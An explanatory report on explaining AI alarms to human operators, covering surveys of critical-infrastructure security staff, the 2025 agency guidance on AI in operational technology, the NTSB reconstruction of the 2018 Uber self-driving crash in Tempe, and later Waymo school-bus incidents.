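The number of alarms makes all of this worse. *Alarm Flood Reduction in Critical Infrastructures* (Schönböck, Retschitzegger et al., 2025) describes operators of energy and traffic systems who must pick out the critical situations from a constant flood of alarms. Participants in the second Cardiff and Purdue survey said that staff hesitate to report something suspicious if doing so would slow production, and that people who have seen the same harmless alarm many times become desensitized to it.

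### Missing data and locked devices

The interviewees named limited data collection as a barrier to adopting AI. In the surveys by Asiri and colleagues, one participant said that the devices closest to the physical process keep no logs that are useful for security and don't record even basics such as the address a command came from. In the first survey, 97% of participants rated data from such devices as highly volatile, meaning that it disappears quickly if nobody captures it, and three quarters said that collecting it takes a lot of effort.

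Supplier contracts and network hardware can also be obstacles. One incident response lead said they were not allowed to log on to equipment owned by suppliers such as Siemens or Schneider, and needed the supplier's approval to install security tools on it. Some network switches in plants stop copying traffic to the monitoring system when they are busy, so a short burst of malicious activity may leave no trace.

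These gaps limit what any explanation can achieve. A detector can only point to components it receives data from, and identifying the right device helps little if that device has already overwritten the evidence. For some plants, better logging may improve diagnosis more than a better attribution method would.

### What the design panel wanted on the screen

Nunes and colleagues expected to design a new way of drawing network traffic. The experts showed little interest in how the traffic looked and asked for other things:

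- **The device's job.** An IP address, the number that identifies a device on a network, rarely helps. Staff need to know what the device controls.
- **The consequences.** An alert should say how the attack could affect safety and production, and what it could cost.
- **A confidence rating.** People need to know how sure the system is, with a log that shows how it arrived at the rating.
- **Different views of the same alert.** A network analyst, a safety engineer and a director all take part in the decision and understand different parts of it.

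From an alert that met these requests, operators might learn that someone is sending unusual commands to the controller that doses chlorine, that the water could become unsafe, and how much stopping the line would cost per hour. Only the log behind the confidence rating would explain the model. The rest is information about the plant, which software could supply without using any details of how the detector works.

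The panel cared about consequences because responding to an attack on a plant can itself be dangerous or expensive. Taking equipment offline may stop the intruder but also create a safety problem. The experts said reports typically go from the operations team through specialised engineers and security analysts to the board, although this varies between industries. They said that decisions currently come very late, and that whether anyone does the right thing in time sometimes depends on luck.

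Two of the requests, for confidence ratings and cost estimates, are harder to meet than they look. In the sketches, the confidence rating comes directly from the machine learning model, and such ratings often fail to match how often a model is right. An alert marked "95% confident" could mislead an operator more than one with no rating. The panel admitted that nobody could calculate costs exactly, because they change with the season, the contracts and the length of the stoppage, but it accepted estimates as long as the system showed how uncertain they were.

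All three studies found that an alarm alone gives staff too little to act on. Interviewees stressed the need for help finding the cause, the design panel wanted to know the consequences, and survey participants complained most about missing evidence and missing knowledge of the plant. Some of this difference probably comes from the questions asked. Asiri and colleagues asked mainly about signs of intrusion in computers and networks and left physical signs, such as odd pressure readings, for later work, whereas Nunes and colleagues asked directly how people make decisions.

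### Keeping a person in charge

The design panel insisted that software should make the decision easier but leave it to people. The second Cardiff and Purdue survey asked 20 professionals about the division of work between people and machines.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must take part in detecting and first analysing possible security events | 19 | 1 | 0 |
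| I often have to decide whether automated alerts are accurate | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Devices may produce incomplete or inconsistent logs | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Human analysts can detect anomalies that automated systems miss | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| It is hard to identify when the system changes and what has changed | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Asiri and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from some of these answers than the statements support. They report that 60% consider human analysts more effective than automated systems, but the statement was only that people catch some anomalies that machines miss. That can be true even if machines catch far more overall. They also conclude that manual checks are necessary because 90% often judge the accuracy of alerts, although that statement describes what people do now. Many participants do this checking for a living, which gave them an interest in the answer.

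Operators nevertheless support human involvement almost unanimously, which is hard to reconcile with the complaints about too many alerts. If a person must check every alert and there are too many to check, the most useful explanation is one that makes each check faster.

### Low trust and the case for pilots

Fung and colleagues found that practitioners have little trust in vendors' technology. That caution seems reasonable, because Gnanasekaran and colleagues warn that vendors' documents on plant monitoring often reflect commercial interests and may overstate the benefits. The poster on the interviews also lists technical capability and regulatory requirements as obstacles, and making the models easier to understand would not remove either.

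Fung and colleagues recommend building trust through interactive pilot projects that demonstrate how a model works. In a pilot, staff can see how the model responds to events they already understand, such as last month's pump failure, and learn which harmless events trigger alarms.

A pilot could raise trust in the tool without showing that the trust is justified. Explanations made the payment analysts at Feedzai more confident but did not improve their decisions. A plant that runs a pilot should therefore also count how many alarms were real and how long staff took to find the cause, with and without the tool.

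### What the security agencies ask for

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is voluntary guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology (OT) means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Nine government agencies from seven countries published the guidance in December 2025, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) as lead authors.

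The agencies list a lack of explainability among the risks of AI because it makes errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit. That can lengthen recovery after a failure and endanger people. They advise operators to ask vendors for "clear and transparent documentation of decision-making processes" with AI outputs, and to explore interpretable models where possible. But they also say that explanation tools are designed to help AI developers, and call it "an open question" whether the techniques would be adequate for plants.

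The agencies want plants to train staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Staff can gather this evidence for a finding without an explanation from the model, even if the model is completely opaque. The agencies also say that operators must understand how the number of false alarms compares with the base rate of real events.

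**Human oversight.** The guidance states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the protection of people and property from physical harm. Under the guidance, when AI only gives advice, staff can put that advice through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. AI that controls equipment needs more caution because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. The agencies recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved, and building in points where a safety threshold or a second sensor triggers human intervention.

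Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds in advance for switching back, and plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. Manual control also requires staff to keep their skills in running the plant by hand, which the agencies expect to fade if staff rely heavily on AI.

The agencies warn most strongly against large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. But they do not exclude all AI from safety work. Their examples of AI in industry include small predictive models inside local controllers that help maintain a known safe state.

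The warning is relevant to newer research systems that explain plant alarms in words. A language model that only describes an alarm raised by a separate detector does not make a safety decision. The system by Woo and colleagues comes closer to making one, because its language model sometimes decides whether to raise an alarm. Even a description alone can affect safety if it leads an operator to inspect the wrong valve.

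Like the interviewees, the agencies are wary of vendors. They tell operators to negotiate contracts that require explicit details of any AI features, to demand notice if a vendor finds that its AI can give improper advice, and to keep the ability to turn AI features off. These demands are easier to verify than a general promise of explainability, because a plant can test whether it can turn the features off.

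### Whether meeting these needs would help

Interviews and surveys can show what people find difficult, what they would refuse to use and which assumptions researchers have got wrong. Nunes and colleagues dropped their original plan after one session of about two hours with the panel. But when people say they need something, they are predicting that it would help, and they can be wrong, even about their own work.

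*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a field test in which 12 analysts at a European security operations centre reviewed six cases built from real office-network alarms. They had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why. They decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Some of the correct decisions may have been lucky, since there were only two options.

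Neither the analysts' experience nor their self-confidence predicted whether they would explain the alarms correctly. Some also said that information was missing, although Moosmann and colleagues had given them all the necessary tools. If the same happens in plants, operators who ask for more information may need help finding or interpreting what they already have. The test did not include AI explanations, so it cannot show whether they would have helped, and its alarms came from a single company.

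No published trial from 2026 seems to have tested AI explanations on people who handle plant alarms. Adoption is still limited, according to an expert quoted in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, though some organisations are trying out assistants based on language models. Most research still uses recorded data. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) proposes a procedure for finding why a plant detector fails, and tests it on public datasets including SWaT and WADI. The paper warns that the procedure's recommendations can be wrong in either direction, and advises controlled comparisons before anyone changes a working system.

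Researchers could run a trial with people on a test plant such as SWaT. They could stage attacks, ordinary faults and false alarms, give half the participants an explanation, and measure how quickly and how often each group finds the true cause. Recruiting might also be easier than for interviews, because participants would not have to reveal anything about their employer's defences.

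## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe, explained from its records

After a crash on a public road, investigators have to find the cause in whatever records the vehicle and its makers kept, whereas researchers who stage an attack in a test plant already know what caused the alarm. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces what the software computed in the last seconds before the impact.

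The NTSB looks for the causes of crashes so that others can prevent similar ones. It does not assign blame or liability, and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages.

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. It could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped. An employee, called the operator, sat in the driver's seat and had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

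### How the software predicted where things would go

The software dealt with each object near the car in five steps:

1. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected the object.
2. The software labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
3. It assigned the object a goal based on the label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" got no goal, and neither did pedestrians away from a crosswalk.
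4. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, its tracking history, to predict a path.
5. If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's route or speed.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a flaw in the fourth step. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. Suppose the sensors place a person six metres to the left of the car's lane, then five metres, then four. Any two of these positions show that the person is moving towards the lane. If the label changes at every reading, the software has only one position to use each time, so it cannot detect the movement.

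### The last six seconds

The table follows the woman's label and predicted path. The car was in the right-hand lane, and she was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
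| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The software never predicted that she would cross the road. The lost history accounts for most of the "stationary" predictions, but not for the predictions that she would travel along the left lane. The software made those when a label lasted long enough for it to use some history, because traveling along the lane was the goal it gave to vehicles and bicycles there.

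At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second). To stop in that distance, it needed a constant deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22} \approx 8.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

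Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, so braking could not reach the 7 m/s² limit within 1.2 seconds. According to police tests, the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. In theory, that would have been just enough to avoid the crash if full braking had begun at once.

Instead, the software began what Uber called "action suppression". For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert her when this second began. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision afterwards, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

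The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. The worry had some basis, since another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking. Action suppression made sense as a precaution only if the operator was watching the road.

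### The operator and the company

Footage from a camera facing the operator shows she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until one second before it. Records from streaming services show that her account was playing a television programme for the whole trip.

She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet, which showed the route and let operators log unusual events. The tablet's data show that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

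Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much better there than the dashboard video suggests. The woman appears in the video only about two seconds before the impact, so judging by the video alone, even an attentive operator would have had little chance. In a police test, however, an officer driving the same car at walking pace saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time.

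The investigators then asked why safety depended so heavily on one person. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The company had no safety division and rarely reviewed the videos from the cameras facing its operators. It also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

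The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds it inexplicable that the NTSB put the operator first, because many uneventful trips on the same route inevitably make a driver less vigilant.

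The NTSB's findings partly support Green. It wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and become more complacent the better the automation works. The operator had completed the route 73 times. But the operator was also watching a show against company rules, which is more than a lapse of attention. Green and the NTSB largely agree about what happened, so more data from the car would not settle which cause should come first.

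### What the investigators needed

The NTSB explained the crash as a chain of causes, and investigators tested several of them by asking what would have happened without them. The explanation required many kinds of records.

| Record | What would have been missing without it |
|---|---|
| Log of labels and predicted paths | That the sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact |
| Uber's description of its design | Why a new label changed the prediction, and why the car did not brake |
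| Video of the operator | Where she was looking, and for how long |
| Streaming and tablet data | Grounds to doubt her account |
| Tests at the site | Whether an attentive driver could have seen the woman in time |
| Company records and interviews | Why nobody had noticed or prevented the phone use |

The first two records are useful only together. The design description explains why the label changes in the log mattered, and the log shows that a possible weakness in the design played a part in this crash.

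Both came from Uber, and the chief of staff of its self-driving group was on the team that produced the automation report. Volvo's factory-fitted recorders kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact. Their data confirmed Uber's figures for the car's movements but could not confirm the labels or predicted paths, which only Uber's system recorded.

The early account of the crash also had to be corrected. In May 2018, the local radio station KJZZ (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that the system was not designed to alert the driver to a possible collision. The NTSB's final report, published 20 months after the crash, found that the system did alert the driver, but the alert came too late to help.

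Volvo ran a simulation to test whether the car's standard automatic braking would have prevented the crash. The braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car's speed was at the limit of what Volvo's pedestrian system could handle. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

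Uber reran the crash data through a newer version of its software, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In the simulation, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from Uber's own simulation. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show which changes mattered.

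It is still unclear why the software took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The NTSB writes that the software never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. That does not fit the NTSB's own description of the design, in which the software could recognise pedestrians anywhere and the crosswalk affected the goal it assigned to them.

The NTSB's reports contain no feature attribution, which might have helped engineers improve the classifier by showing which parts of the sensor data contributed to the label "vehicle". Engineers did not need it to find the most important fixes. Any classifier will sometimes be wrong, so the software should keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and the car should brake even if it cannot avoid the collision entirely.

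### A warning during the drive and reasons afterwards

During the drive, the operator needed a warning early enough to act on, not all this detail. In the 0.2 seconds after Uber's alert, the car travelled less than four metres. According to the simulation, Volvo's disabled system would have warned her 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 50 metres away. Full braking would have stopped the car in about 22 metres, leaving her roughly 1.4 seconds to look up and brake.

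In that time, nobody can read that an object has changed from "vehicle" to "other" and back. A sound that means "brake" is better, but only if it is right often enough for the operator to act on it without checking first, so false alarms matter as much here as in a control room.

The changing labels could have supported an earlier warning, since they were a sign that Uber's software had not recognised the object. But if labels also change constantly for parked cars, bushes and other harmless things, an operator would soon learn to ignore such warnings.

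The crash cannot show whether a display of the software's detections and predictions would have kept the operator attentive, because the tablet did not explain them. Such a display might even have made things worse by giving the operator more to read. The NTSB noted that, after Uber removed the second crew member, the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The research it cites found that people monitoring automated systems detect failures less well when failures are rare, but did not test explanations.

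Uber's changes after the crash aimed to keep operators attentive rather than help them understand the automated driving system. The company put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

Afterwards the priorities are reversed. Investigators can spend months on details that would only distract a driver, and they know when the impact happened, so they can work backwards from it. (Engineers tracing a manipulated sensor after an incident in a plant can also try several starting points.)

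### Reporting rules and their gaps

An investigation like the one in Tempe takes many months, so regulators also collect shorter reports from companies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, requires reports of certain crashes under Standing General Order 2021-01. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says that the girl reported minor injuries. For its preliminary account, the NTSB could also use footage from a school surveillance camera, a source independent of Waymo.

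Such a report can be very brief. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Miami Beach in July 2026. A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo taxi. Waymo had to report the crash because the cyclist went to hospital. The report's narrative, with the exact date and street names removed, describes how the people and vehicles moved but not what the software detected or predicted. That may be enough when the taxi was stationary. A similar report about Tempe would have recorded that the car hit a pedestrian at 39 mph, but omitted everything in the table of labels.

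California requires companies to report each year how often their self-driving software hands control back to a person. The NTSB relays the criticism that a company could lower its count by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations, while a more cautious company would look worse.

Data recording was no better regulated at the time of the crash. NHTSA's 2017 guidance listed it among 12 safety elements, but companies did not have to follow the guidance. After Tempe, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads, and to evaluate each one. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. The NTSB closed the recommendation to Uber in April 2024, after another developer had bought the self-driving group, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

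### Waymo and the school buses

A dangerous error that does not end in a crash may not appear in these reports. In September 2025, a Waymo taxi drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* shows that the agency opened an investigation that October because of a media report, and had received no report of the problem from the manufacturer. In December, the agency formally asked Waymo for information to establish how widespread the problem was and find similar incidents.

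Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles the same month. In the NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company stated that its cars would sometimes stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had already updated the software on all the affected cars by 17 November.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo taxi stopped correctly for a school bus picking up pupils. Its software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise the car. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was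 hurt.

In Tempe, a person failed to correct the software, whereas in Austin the software stopped the car and requested help from a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. To explain that answer as well, investigators need to know what the assistant could see, how clear the picture was, and how much time there was to reply. The preliminary account does not cover these points. It also does not explain why the software requested help, or whether it could have rejected an answer that conflicted with the flashing lights its cameras should have detected.

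On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* states that most of the reported incidents happened after the software update, and that the agency wants to identify the causes. Either the update did not fix the fault, or the incidents had other causes, such as wrong answers from assistants. Reporting may also have become more complete once the authorities were looking for incidents, so the count alone does not show that the cars got worse.

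The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause for the Waymo school bus incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### If a single model did all the driving

Investigators could follow the Tempe software because its designers had divided driving into steps, each of which passed on a result that people could read, such as a label, a goal or a path. If a single trained model had turned sensor data directly into steering and braking, the log might have contained only the sensor data and the resulting commands. Investigators would then have seen that the car did not brake, but would have had no sequence of labels to show them why. The question the NTSB left open about the classifier would have applied to the whole system.

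With the sensor data and the exact version of the model, they could still rerun the last six seconds with one thing changed, such as removing the bicycle or adding a crosswalk. If the car braked for the woman without the bicycle, they would know that the bicycle had made a difference. Journalists tested Rotterdam's welfare model in much the same way. But as with altered code, the model's response to an unfamiliar scene could be misleading. They could use feature attribution to choose which changes to try first.

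Developers could also train the model to output labels and predicted paths alongside its driving commands. These outputs would be easy to read, but they would explain the driving only if the commands depended on them. Otherwise, the model could correctly output "pedestrian crossing" and still fail to brake.

Repairs to a single model would also be harder to check. Uber could change the rule that discarded an object's history, but engineers would probably have to retrain a single model, then test whether it now stopped for people crossing the road and whether it had become worse at anything else.

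None of this would affect the evidence about the operator and the company, which came from outside the driving software. But investigators would depend even more on complete sensor recordings, because they could not rerun the model without them. A factory recorder that keeps a few seconds of speed and braking data would not be enough.
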